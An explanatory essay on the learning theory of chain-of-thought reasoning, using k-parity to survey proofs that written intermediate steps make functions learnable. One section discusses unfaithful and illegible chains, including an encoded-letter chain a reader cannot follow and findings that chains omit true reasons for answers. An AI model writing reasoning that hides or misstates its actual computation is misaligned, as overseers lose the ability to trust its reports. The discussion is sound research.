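# Chain of thought as written-out decomposition: what reasoning steps make learnable and what they reveal

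## Parity, written reasoning steps and the question they raise

A chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its answer. For example, a model multiplying two four-digit numbers may first write out the partial products and then their sum. A model can learn to write such text from training examples that contain worked steps. Malach (2023) notes in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that it can also come from a prompt that asks the model to "think step by step".

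Chains of thought interest theorists because some functions are easy to compute in small steps but very hard to learn from inputs and answers alone. The standard example is parity, which asks whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is simple enough for proofs, and anyone can write down correct steps for it in advance. This makes it a good case for studying how the written steps relate to the function and to the workings of the model that writes them.

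### The parity function and a running example

In the k-parity problem, the input is a string of d bits, but only k of the positions count. The answer is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out from examples which positions count.

Take 16 bits of which eight count, the size that Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use for their own illustration. (They write the bits as +1 and −1, which turns parity into a product, but the function is the same.) Let the relevant positions be 1, 4, 5, 8, 10, 11, 14 and 16, and let the input be

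1010 1101 1010 0100.

The relevant positions then hold 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which includes five ones, so the answer is 1. The whole string contains eight ones, so a learner that counted all of them would incorrectly answer 0. Flipping any relevant bit, such as the one at position 4, changes the answer, but flipping the bit at position 3 does not.

The learner has to choose from "d choose k" possible sets of positions, where d is the number of bits and k is the number of relevant positions (*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training*, 2025). With 16 bits and 8 relevant positions, there are 12,870 sets. With 32 bits and 16 relevant positions, there are more than 600 million.

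Someone who knows the positions can compute the parity easily. XOR takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. They can get the parity of eight bits by taking the XOR of the first two, then the XOR of that result and the third bit, and so on to the end.

| Step | Result so far | Next position | Bit there | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the bit at position 1) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
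| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the running-XOR chain 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and its last value is the answer. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trains models on nearly the same chain, but also writes out the first relevant bit, so its chain has k values instead of k − 1. The paper adds that the chain is not unique, since XORing the bits in any order gives the same result.

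### How a model writes the chain

Language models work on tokens, which are small units of text. Here each bit is one token. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and computes each from all the tokens before it. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) call this step "apply-and-append" in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*. The model applies a function to the whole sequence, appends the token it returns, and then applies the same function to the longer sequence.

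For the running example, the first application takes in the 16 input bits and should return 1, the XOR of positions 1 and 4. The second takes in 17 tokens and should return 0, the XOR of the new token and position 5. After seven applications the sequence has 23 tokens, and the 23rd is the answer. Each application needs at most two of the tokens before it, but the text doesn't indicate which two. That schedule (after token 17 use position 5, after token 18 use position 8) must be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

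Each application is a single pass, meaning one run of the input through the model's fixed number of layers to produce one token. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can use only the results of the layer below within a pass, so a model with L layers performs at most L operations in succession. A longer input gives every layer more positions to process in parallel, but it adds no layers. Writing a token and feeding it back in does add depth, because the result of one pass becomes part of the input to the next. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) says that the chain "externalises" the intermediate computation.

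He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation of constant depth, such as a single pass, can reach on it. Malach defines length complexity as the number of intermediate tokens that a class of models needs to compute a class of functions. This number depends on how many earlier values each token may combine. If each may combine only two, the running example takes seven tokens. If each may combine four, it takes three: one for the first four bits, one that adds three more, and one that adds the last. For parity in general, Malach proves that the number of tokens falls in proportion to the number of values each may combine, while the resources needed to learn each token by gradient methods grow exponentially with that number.

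Supervision on answers alone gives the model only the 16 bits and the final 1. Intermediate supervision also trains it on the correct intermediate steps. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, describe the usual way to do this with language models, which is to append the steps to the input as one longer sequence. As Malach points out, each step is then both the correct label for the tokens before it and part of the input for the tokens after it.

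Early in training, a model that continues from its own steps can write a wrong value even when it executes the current step correctly. Suppose it writes 0 as the first value instead of 1. A correctly executed second step would then give 1, where the correct chain has 0. Teacher forcing avoids this by giving the model the correct earlier steps during training. In use, the model continues from whatever it has written, so errors can accumulate. Wies and colleagues prove that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps under teacher forcing. If each of seven steps fails 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 7% of the time.

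### Parity as a graph of small parts

A decomposition is a way of computing a function as a graph of simpler functions, with the outputs of earlier ones feeding later ones. The graph for the running-XOR chain has a row of 16 points at the bottom, one for each input bit, and seven XOR nodes above them, rising to the right. The lowest node receives arrows from positions 1 and 4. The next receives one arrow from that node and one from position 5, and so on up to the seventh, whose output is the answer. Eight of the input points send no arrows, and no node receives more than two.

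Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it has a graph of this kind, with polynomially many parts (a number bounded by a fixed power of the input size) that each take only a small constant number of inputs. Parity qualifies. A single node with eight incoming arrows would also describe the example correctly, but it is not sparse because the number of arrows grows with k.

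Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can compute in polynomial time has this property, because any such function can be translated into a circuit of polynomially many logic gates, each with only a few inputs. The theorem guarantees that each function has at least one sparse graph, but not that this graph is unique.

### Representing, learning and revealing

Discussions of chain of thought often run together three questions that have separate answers.

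One question is whether any weights exist that let the model compute the function. For 16 bits they do, since a table of 65,536 rows is enough, so the question is only interesting as inputs grow. Wen and colleagues prove that for long inputs and a suitable range of k, a simplified one-layer transformer can compute parity without writing any steps. Such results depend on how precisely the model stores its numbers, as He and colleagues show. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model can count the ones in the input in one pass and so find their parity. It cannot do this with constant precision, and on long random inputs the best accuracy it can reach on the parity of all the bits is barely above 50%.

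Even if such weights exist, training may not find them from the available data in a reasonable time. Danhofer and colleagues state that compositional sparsity explains efficient representation but does not guarantee efficient learning from input–output pairs. Parity illustrates this gap, because proofs in several settings show that training on answers alone requires exponential computation, while training on intermediate steps requires far less.

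The remaining question is whether the written steps reveal how a trained model reached its answer. Suppose the model writes 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and the answer is right. Its last pass may have taken the sixth value and the bit at position 16 and returned their XOR, as in the table. Or it may have counted the ones at all eight relevant positions afresh, without using the chain. The text is identical in both cases, but an experimenter could distinguish them by changing the sixth value from 1 to 0 and letting the model finish. A model that relies on the chain will now answer 0, while one that counts afresh will still answer 1.

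A chain is faithful if it reflects the information and steps that the model relied on for its answer. It is legible if a human reader can follow its text. The model that counts afresh writes a chain that is legible but not faithful. A chain can also be faithful but not legible. A model might write letters for bits and swap the code at every step, so that "a" stands for 1 at odd steps and 0 at even ones. Its chain for the running example would be a, a, a, b, b, b, a. If each pass depends on the letter before it, the chain is faithful, but a reader who doesn't know the code will see a pattern unrelated to XOR. Legibility is also a matter of degree. Even the plain chain of bits doesn't show which positions the model used, and a reader would have to compare many inputs and chains to work them out.

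### Why interpretability needs an answer

Whether chains reveal anything matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), the field rests on the assumptions that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network runs that algorithm. In other words, a learned function should split into simpler parts that exist somewhere in the weights. Finding those parts is hard, and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) says it is unclear how best to split a network into individual mechanisms, "if such mechanisms exist".

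Researchers also need a way to judge a proposed split. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, score an explanation on faithfulness and complexity, and look for ways to restructure a model so that its parts are simpler but its function is unchanged. A faithful and legible chain would give researchers, in plain text, a list of pieces that they otherwise have to search the weights to find. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, sets a stricter standard. A mechanistic explanation must identify particular components, show how they form a circuit, predict new cases and hold up under interventions on the model. The textbook treats natural-language rationales as useful clues, but not as explanations.

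### Three views of the written steps

On one view, the written steps spell out the function's own decomposition. Danhofer and colleagues come close to this view when they write that exposing intermediate steps can guide a model "toward the correct hierarchical decomposition" and make the trained network easier to interpret.

Others regard the chain as working memory that carries results from one pass to the next, allowing more successive operations than a single pass can perform. He et al. argue that the content of the chain is necessary on tasks whose accuracy ceiling is below 100%, but that none of their theorems "requires the chain to be faithful or human-readable".

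Sceptics hold that a chain is one route to the answer and need not explain the model that wrote it. A paper by He and colleagues cites the findings behind this doubt. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that chains often leave out the true reasons for an answer, and other experiments reproduced some of the gains from written reasoning with meaningless filler tokens.

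The disagreement is about four points, which the eight-bit example illustrates. Many different chains correctly compute the parity of eight bits, so a given chain could show any of several decompositions. A person who wrote the training data may have chosen that decomposition, or it may have come from the model's own training. A model that answers without writing any steps may or may not compute the same seven XORs in its layers. And a written 1 may or may not represent the running result that a reader takes it to be.

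## Why parity is hard to learn from answers alone and easy with intermediate steps

The three views differ on what written steps reveal, but share the premise that correct steps make parity much easier to learn. The evidence for this premise is a handful of proofs and small experiments. Each proof depends on assumptions about the network, the training method and the supplied steps.

### Why answers alone give almost no signal

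Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. Training measures the model's average error on the examples, called the loss, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it. Training then uses these effects, which make up the gradient, to adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This works well when a partly correct model makes fewer errors than a wrong one, which isn't the case for parity.

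Suppose a learner in the running example has found seven of the eight relevant positions but has 15 in place of 16. Its answer is right exactly when the bits at positions 15 and 16 agree, which is half the time, so it does no better than guessing. The same holds for any two different sets of positions. Their parities disagree when the positions that belong to only one of the sets hold an odd number of ones, which happens on exactly half of all inputs. Different parities are therefore uncorrelated under uniform inputs, where every bit is an independent fair coin toss.

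Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this fact into a bound on the gradient. Let H be a set of candidate functions that are all uncorrelated with one another, let |H| be their number, and pick one at random as the target. Let F² be an upper limit on the squared length of the gradient of the model's output, averaged over inputs. F then measures how strongly the output reacts to changes in the weights. The variance of the loss gradient across the possible targets is at most

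F² / |H|.

Variance here is the average squared distance between the gradient for one target and the mean gradient over all targets. If it is tiny, the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity is correct.

With half the squared error as the loss, the only term of the gradient that depends on the target is the average over inputs of the target's value times the gradient of the model's output. This term measures how strongly the target correlates with that gradient. No fixed function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own average squared size. Here that total is at most F², so the average over the |H| candidates is at most F²/|H|, which gives the bound.

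The running example has 12,870 candidates, so the gradient for the true target typically differs from the mean by F/113 or less. For 64 bits with 32 relevant positions, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates, and the difference shrinks to less than a billionth of F. Standard 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits, so rounding alone could hide it.

The proofs add noise to the gradient to show that a weak signal makes learning fail. The learner can query the gradient at any weights, but the result may be off by up to a fixed amount. If the true gradient is within that amount of the mean gradient over all targets, the query can return the mean, which carries no information about the target. Wies and colleagues state the result for gradient errors that shrink exponentially with the number of bits d. Even with errors this small, a learner that makes only polynomially many queries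 ends up with an error rate of almost exactly one half for nearly every target.

Their theorem concerns gradients averaged over all possible inputs. Kim and Suzuki extend it to a finite training set, where the cancellation is less exact. On n examples, two different parities typically have a correlation of about 1/√n instead of zero, which leaves a little more information in the gradient and weakens the guarantee. With exponentially many examples, learning from answers still takes more than polynomially many requests. With polynomially many examples, the theorem rules out only learners that make fewer requests than a certain power of d.

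Oddly, this means parity may become harder for gradient methods as the training set grows. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained transformers without a chain of thought on 20-bit inputs with six relevant positions, making many passes over the same data. A four-layer model reached perfect accuracy with 50,000 examples but failed with a million. Kim and Suzuki's theorem doesn't cover this experiment, which had no deliberately misleading noise.

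### What the hardness results leave open

Parity is easy for a method that can compare individual examples. Let each position have an unknown that equals 1 if the position counts and 0 if it does not. The input from the running example, 1010 1101 1010 0100, has ones at positions 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. Its answer is 1, so the unknowns for those eight positions add up to an odd number. Every example gives one such equation, and about d of them determine all d unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the relevant positions in roughly d³ steps. For 16 bits, 20 random examples are usually enough.

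The answers therefore contain all the information a learner needs, but averaging over examples makes it very hard to extract. This is why Kim and Suzuki specify that the model in their theorem processes each example separately and learns only from the averaged gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to the training method, since the bound holds however complex the network is. They connect it to an older theory of statistical queries, which studies learners that can get averages over the data but can't see individual examples.

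Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from one example or a small batch. The variance bound is evidence that parity is hard to learn with this method, but not proof. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, note that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Wies and colleagues therefore limit their negative result for parity to full gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every update. They note that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently from complex, non-random starting weights, whereas ordinary training starts from random ones.

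Wies and colleagues originally stated their theorem for any error of the given size. Kim and Suzuki correct this in a footnote, because the proof works only for certain adversarial errors, chosen to hide the target. Ordinary rounding errors need not hide it.

Wen and colleagues prove another hardness result, which needs no noise and covers stochastic gradient descent. It assumes limited memory, whereas Gaussian elimination has to store about d equations of d bits each. If training has less memory than the order of d times k bits and reads the data only a constant number of times, the model can't retain enough about past examples to work out the relevant positions. It then needs a number of examples exponential in k to do better than chance. The proof depends on the limit on passes. When the same researchers trained transformers on 10,000 examples for up to 1,000 passes, again with 20 bits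 and six relevant positions, nearly all of them learned the parity without a chain, though five passes were enough with one.

Wies and colleagues also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time can't be learned from inputs and answers alone by any polynomial-time algorithm. These functions have no shortcut like Gaussian elimination. But someone who knows a circuit for such a function can write out the value of each logic gate as an intermediate step, and Wies and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on those values learns the function efficiently. Malach later proved a similar result for simpler predictors. Unlike with parity, the advantage of intermediate steps for these functions doesn't depend on a weakness of gradient descent.

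### How intermediate steps restore the signal

Kim and Suzuki use a different chain from the running XOR. They pair up the relevant bits, take the XOR of each pair, pair up the results, and continue until one value remains. This gives a tree of two-bit parities. For the running example it looks like this:

| Token | Computed from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | positions 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 18 | positions 5 and 8 | 0 |
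| 19 | positions 10 and 11 | 1 |
| 20 | positions 14 and 16 | 1 |
| 21 | tokens 17 and 18 | 1 |
| 22 | tokens 19 and 20 | 0 |
| 23 | tokens 21 and 22 | 1 |

The tree has seven values, like the running XOR, but only three levels.

The network is a one-layer transformer. For every token it writes, it has one adjustable weight for each earlier position. Its attention mechanism turns these weights into shares that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the earlier values. A fixed function then turns the average into the output. Bits are written as +1 and −1, so two equal bits average to +1 or −1, and two different bits average to 0. The function returns +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, which is the parity of the two bits. The network can therefore combine two bits correctly before any training, and it only has to learn which two positions to use for each token.

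All weights start at zero, so every earlier position has the same share. The loss adds up the errors on all seven tokens, and teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier values.

Token 17's two children in the tree are positions 1 and 4, so its correct value is the product of the bits at those positions. The gradient contains sums, over all n training examples, of the correct value of token 17 multiplied by the values at two earlier positions. For positions 1 and 4, this product is +1 on every example, so the sum is n. For a wrong pair, such as positions 1 and 5, the product is +1 about as often as −1, and the terms mostly cancel. Kim and Suzuki show that the sums for wrong pairs generally stay within about √(n log d). With 10,000 examples, the sum for the correct pair is 10,000, and the sums for wrong pairs are a few hundred at most in magnitude.

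No single position correlates with token 17 by itself. The gradient for position 1's weight still has a strong term because position 4 is already part of the average, and the gradient for position 4's weight has one because position 1 is too. Each weight's gradient also includes a weak accidental term for every other position, about d in total. The strong term dominates only if each accidental correlation, about 1/√n, is well below 1/d, so the number of examples n has to grow slightly faster than d².

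Under that condition, the gradient is of order 1/d² at the two correct positions and smaller at all others. Kim and Suzuki then take one very large gradient step, which raises the two correct weights until each position gets a share of nearly one half. With this same update, the model learns to compute every token in the tree. It doesn't have to learn tokens 17 and 18 before token 21, because teacher forcing supplies their correct values.

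Intermediate steps reduce the number of possibilities to search. Token 17 has 120 possible input pairs, and token 23 has 231 because its inputs can also include tokens 17 to 22. All seven tokens together have 1,211 possible pairs, compared with 12,870 possible sets of eight positions without intermediate steps. For 64 bits with 32 relevant positions, there are 96,751 pairs, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ sets.

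The positive theorem holds for any gradient errors up to a size slightly below 1/d², including adversarial ones. The proven gap between the two kinds of training is smaller than these counts suggest. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with errors of the same size and somewhat more than d¹¹ examples, learning from answers alone needs more than a small power of d requests, while learning with intermediate steps needs a single update. The gap becomes exponential only when the number of examples is also exponential.

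### Training on the model's own steps

This proof relies heavily on teacher forcing. Without it, the untrained network averages many values of +1 and −1, gets something close to 0, and outputs −1 almost regardless of the input. The first level can still learn because it reads the input bits directly, but the higher levels receive nearly constant, uninformative values. Accumulating errors can also swamp the useful part of the gradient.

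Kim and Suzuki deal with this by adding a filter that checks the network's outputs on extra random strings without labels. While a level's outputs are almost all −1, the filter sets the levels above it to zero so that they don't learn from meaningless values. Each update then solves one level of the tree, so the whole parity takes log₂ k updates, or three in the running example. This version drops teacher forcing but keeps intermediate supervision, because the loss still compares every token with its correct value.

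The experiments tested four training regimes on 64-bit inputs with 8, 16 or 32 relevant positions. Each model trained on 100,000 examples, with learning rates much smaller than the proofs require.

| Training regime | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: only the final answer enters the loss | failed | failed | failed |
| Plain chain: all steps enter the loss, and the model continues from its own steps | solved | failed | failed |
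| Chain with teacher forcing | solved | solved | solved |
| Chain with the consistency filter | solved | solved | solved |

The direct model failed even though it also wrote a chain. Kim and Suzuki applied the network to its own output k − 1 times, so it could perform at least as many successive operations as the other models. But with no labels for the intermediate tokens, its weights stayed nearly uniform and its output close to zero on every input. Replacing the repeated application with a network of several layers did not help. To learn parity in this setting, then, a model needs some signal about what the intermediate values should be, as well as enough computation.

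Even with correct labels for every step, the plain chain model failed at k = 16 and k = 32, which have three and four intermediate levels. It succeeded at k = 8, which has two. At k = 32 it got much better at predicting the steps, but its final answer never improved on a constant guess, and training eventually became unstable. The last token depends on every level below it, so the model can't give an informative answer until it has solved all of them. The filtered model also learned in stages, but its error on the steps dropped sharply each time it solved a level and could start on the next.

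The experiment shows that correct labels for every step don't guarantee success when a model has to build on its own early mistakes. It used small networks with the two-bit parity function built in, so it doesn't show that a large language model would fail under the same conditions.

### Recurrent networks

Kim and Suzuki built on Wies and colleagues, who had already proved that recurrent networks, an older type of model, can learn parity when the intermediate steps are supplied. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each token to the next. Wies and colleagues used teacher forcing to train such a network on the tree of pairwise parities for a hidden subset containing half of the input bits.

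The proof by Wies and colleagues uses a measure of how complicated each output is as a function of the tokens before it. The measure grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence but exponentially with the number of tokens on which an output depends. When the steps are written out, each value depends on two earlier tokens and a polynomial of degree two describes it, so Wies and colleagues conclude that the network reaches any desired accuracy after polynomially many updates. Without the steps, the answer depends on d/2 bits at once, and the measure becomes exponential. By the earlier argument about gradients, full gradient descent then needs exponentially many updates.

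They also ran the comparison on a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, with inputs of 8 to 256 bits. At 32 bits, the model showed no sign of learning from answers alone after more than two million updates, but it learned easily with the intermediate steps. When a model did learn, its accuracy jumped abruptly, passing 95% soon after it rose above chance.

The length of the chain in these experiments is proportional to d. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate labels would give a similar advantage.

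### Where the trained model looks

The proof by Wen and colleagues uses the running XOR and also describes the attention pattern that training produces. In the running example, suppose the model has just written the first value, the XOR of positions 1 and 4. Given that value, the next one depends only on the bit at position 5, so this is the only input position that correlates with the next token. At each step, the model therefore has to find one position among d, which is even easier than finding a pair.

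In the proof, training goes through three phases. The output layer first learns the correlation with the right position. This gives the attention weights a gradient that favours the same position, and attention concentrates there almost completely. The output layer can then learn how to combine the current value with the bit that attention has retrieved. Training takes a constant number of updates and, up to logarithmic factors, a number of examples proportional to d. Without a chain, the memory-based hardness result applies to the same small transformer, which would need exponentially many examples.

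Experiments with standard transformers show the same pattern. On 30-bit inputs with up to four relevant positions, the number of examples needed without a chain grew exponentially with k, the number of relevant positions. On 100-bit inputs, a transformer with one layer and one attention head needed more than the ten million examples allowed once k reached four. With a chain, it learned every case the researchers tried, up to k = 100, and the number of examples needed grew about linearly with k. In a model trained on 40-bit inputs with 20 relevant positions, each token of the chain attended mainly to the relevant position for that step, so in this case the researchers could identify the relevant positions from the attention weights.

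Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary mathematical text. They gave Qwen2-7B, a language model from Alibaba, grade-school word problems, once with worked solutions and once with answers only. Its attention was more concentrated when the text included worked solutions. This is weak evidence, because their measure takes the most concentrated point in each text, and a longer text has more chances to contain a highly concentrated point. A second comparison avoids this problem by giving the same worked solutions to two versions of the model. The version with extra training in mathematics had more concentrated attention than the original, but that training changed many things besides the model's exposure to written steps.

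### Parity over all the input bits

If every input bit counts, there is only one possible target function. The variance argument depends on a large set of possible targets, so it doesn't cover this case by itself. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, instead approach this case by asking how well a model that fits its training examples perfectly will do on new ones.

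Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest parity in that sum. Parity over T bits has degree T, while each step of a running XOR has degree two.

Lintilhac and Shaikh construct a transformer by hand that computes such functions. To compute a parity, its attention averages the relevant bits, and a small network then maps that average to "odd" or "even". For 16 bits, the output has to switch 16 times as the number of ones goes from 0 to 16, compared with twice for two bits. More switching makes the output more sensitive to small changes in the weights. The sharpness of the loss measures this sensitivity, and for a single parity their bound on it grows with the cube of the degree. Low sharpness and small weights together bound the error on new inputs.

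For parity over T bits, the bound on the error grows exponentially with T when the model answers in one pass, but only linearly when it uses a chain of two-bit steps, because it repeats an easy step T times. The linear growth holds only if another term in the bound, which describes how the sharpness changes when the weights move, does not grow too fast with T. The formula Lintilhac and Shaikh derive for this term grows very fast, but the effect they measured was far smaller.

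The result compares two upper limits on the error. A high limit for the single pass doesn't prove that the error is high, so this is weaker evidence than a proof of hardness. The bound also assumes an idealised learner, which finds weights that fit the training data perfectly and are no larger or more sensitive than those of the hand-built transformer. In experiments on 20-bit functions of degree one to five, trained models met this condition by a wide margin. Those models answered in a single pass, and the researchers couldn't get training to converge above degree five. The experiments therefore support the link between degree and difficulty but don't test the prediction about chains.

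### What the proofs assume about the steps

The four positive results use different networks and different ways of training them.

| Work | Network | Steps supplied | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wies and colleagues | very wide recurrent network in which only the recurrent weights change | tree of pairwise parities | stochastic gradient descent with teacher forcing |
| Kim and Suzuki | one-layer transformer with attention based on position alone and a built-in two-bit parity | tree of pairwise parities | noisy full gradient descent, with teacher forcing or a consistency filter |
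| Wen and colleagues | simplified one-layer transformer with fixed token representations and specially chosen starting weights | running XOR | a few updates of stochastic gradient descent on correct chains |
| Lintilhac and Shaikh | small transformer without the usual normalisation layers | running XOR over all bits | none specified, only properties of the final weights |

In all four cases, someone who already knows the function supplies the correct steps. When the parity is over a hidden subset, that person has to know which positions count. None of the proofs covers a model that must find useful steps through reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers.

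Intermediate steps make it easier for training to use the information about which positions matter. They turn a pattern that involves eight bits at once into a series of patterns that involve two, and those are strong enough to show up in an averaged gradient. The steps also reveal the relevant positions. In the running-XOR chain, the XOR of two successive values is the bit at the next relevant position, so a person with 20 chains could almost certainly work out all the positions in the 16-bit example. But 20 answers without any steps would usually be enough too, with Gaussian elimination, so revealing the positions does not by itself explain why the steps help. The tree and the running XOR both break the pattern into two-bit steps, so a model learning from one of them does not make that one the function's own decomposition.

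## The view that written steps are the function's own decomposition

Some theorists hold that written steps help because they follow a structure the function already has. On this view, parity is hard only for a learner that has to learn it all at once. Parity consists of small parts, and a chain of thought writes them out one at a time. Danhofer and colleagues make the most general case, arguing that sparse structure explains the success of deep networks as a whole and that chain of thought is one way to expose it.

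### Every efficiently computable function has a sparse graph

The argument rests on the theorem that any function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The proof starts from a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and changes one cell of a tape at a time. If the whole tape is written out after every step, each row below the last, a cell can differ from the one above it only if the machine was at or next to that cell. A few values in one row therefore determine each value in the next. Logic gates can carry out these local rules, and a computation with polynomially many steps needs only polynomially many gates.

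Some constructions produce gates with many inputs, which Danhofer and colleagues replace with trees of two-input gates. An AND gate with 12 inputs, for example, becomes 11 small AND gates in four levels. The circuit grows by at most a polynomial factor, and its wiring diagram is the sparse graph. In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, Poggio (2025) gives a version with at most three inputs per gate that also covers functions of real numbers, by rounding inputs and outputs to a fixed number of bits.

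A deep network can copy such a graph part by part. Danhofer and colleagues cite an earlier result on how many parameters a network needs to approximate a compositionally sparse function of d variables to within an error ε. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network built like the graph needs on the order of dε⁻². With 16 variables and an error of 0.1, the shallow network needs about 10¹⁶ parameters and the deep one about 1,600, ignoring constant factors.

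A compact network may exist without any practical way to find it from examples. Danhofer and colleagues base this point on a 1986 theorem by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, small circuits can produce outputs that no polynomial-time observer can tell from coin tosses. An efficient learner that could predict new outputs from old ones could tell them from coin tosses, so no such learner exists for these circuits. The circuits are compositionally sparse, so compositional sparsity alone does not make a function efficiently learnable from examples.

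The theorem concerns the worst case, and many narrower classes are learnable. Staircase functions, for example, are sums of parities in which each parity adds one bit to the one before. A network can learn the small parities first and build on them. The parity of eight hidden bits has no such smaller terms, so a learner needs other help.

### Learning a chain one token at a time

Malach's theorem shows how much a written chain can help. If the function for each token is learnable in the usual sense, so is the whole chain. A class of functions is learnable in this sense if, for any chosen error rate ε and failure probability δ, some algorithm can use a finite number of examples to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function with error at most ε.

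The proof treats the T tokens of a chain as T separate learning problems. Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, so each problem is ordinary supervised learning. The learner solves each one with an error of at most ε/T and a failure probability of at most δ/T, so the totals are at most ε and δ.

Like the error bound by Wies and colleagues, this guarantee also holds when a model continues from its own tokens. If the model makes no mistakes when the earlier tokens are correct, it writes the whole chain correctly.

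The tokens can come from very simple predictors. A linear predictor multiplies each earlier token by a fixed weight, adds up the results and, with bits as tokens, writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold. One such predictor can't compute even the XOR of two bits. A chain of them can compute parity, because later predictors can use the tokens that earlier ones wrote. In the running example, let s be the number of ones at the eight relevant positions, which is 5. Four tokens are then enough:

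| Token | Writes 1 if | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | s is at least 8 | 0 |
| 18 | s − 8 × (token 17) is at least 4 | 1 |
| 19 | s − 8 × (token 17) − 4 × (token 18) is at least 2 | 0 |
| 20 | s − 8 × (token 17) − 4 × (token 18) − 2 × (token 19) is at least 1 | 1 |

The chain 0, 1, 0, 1 is the number 5 in binary, and its last digit is the parity. Longer inputs need few extra tokens because the number of binary digits grows with the logarithm of the count. Malach proves this logarithmic length for parity in general, using a known circuit.

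The same approach works for any circuit whose gates compare a weighted sum with a threshold. A linear predictor can write each gate's output as one token, working from the inputs to the answer. Every polynomial-time computation has a circuit of this kind with polynomially many gates. Malach concludes, in his universality theorem, that for every function computable in polynomial time there is a set of training chains from which a linear next-token predictor efficiently learns to approximate it.

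The predictors in his proof can have different weights at each position in the chain, whereas a language model reuses the same weights for every token. Joshi and colleagues show that linear predictors with one fixed set of weights can still simulate any two-layer threshold circuit with s gates in 2s − 1 tokens, given a suitable encoding of the input.

Danhofer and colleagues derive a result close to Malach's from their own theorem. They show that any efficiently computable function is learnable if each small part of one of its decompositions has its own training set. A part that reads three bits has only eight possible inputs, and a learner can search for the right three bits in polynomial time. Poggio describes the training set as a sequence with one token for each gate.

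All these results assume that the learner sees the steps. Malach writes that the difficulty "did not magically 'disappear'" and warns that long chains of internal computation may be costly or impossible to obtain. In his proof, a model that already simulates the target computation generates these chains.

### Multiplication without attention

Malach also tested the idea on multiplying two four-digit numbers, which language models in 2023 did badly. He trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention mechanism on worked solutions to 75% of all possible pairs. Each solution splits both numbers into digits and place values, lists the sixteen digit-by-digit products, evaluates each one and adds up the results.

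On 1,000 new problems, the network gave the exact answer 96.9% of the time. Goat-7B, a much larger transformer trained on less detailed solutions, had the same reported accuracy, and GPT-4 had 5.3%. The task therefore doesn't require attention. The experiment doesn't measure how much the chain contributed, because Malach reports no result for the same network without a chain, and GPT-4 wasn't trained on his solutions.

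The chain also leaves out some of the work. In Malach's sample solution for 1394 × 8618, the network writes sixteen numbers and then writes their sum, 12013492, directly, starting with the leading digit. It writes no carries, although a digit of the sum can depend on many of the sixteen numbers. This addition, the most demanding step, happens inside the network. A network can therefore often succeed with a chain that doesn't split the problem into parts that each depend on only a few values.

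### The conjecture about chain of thought

Danhofer and colleagues move from what a suitable chain could do to what they think chain of thought does. Their Conjecture 1 is that it "explicitly decomposes a compositionally sparse learning problem" into sparse subproblems, each of which a model can learn, so the model doesn't have to learn the whole function in one step. Their example is the question of whether Socrates is mortal, which a chain can break into general reasoning steps, each simpler than the question.

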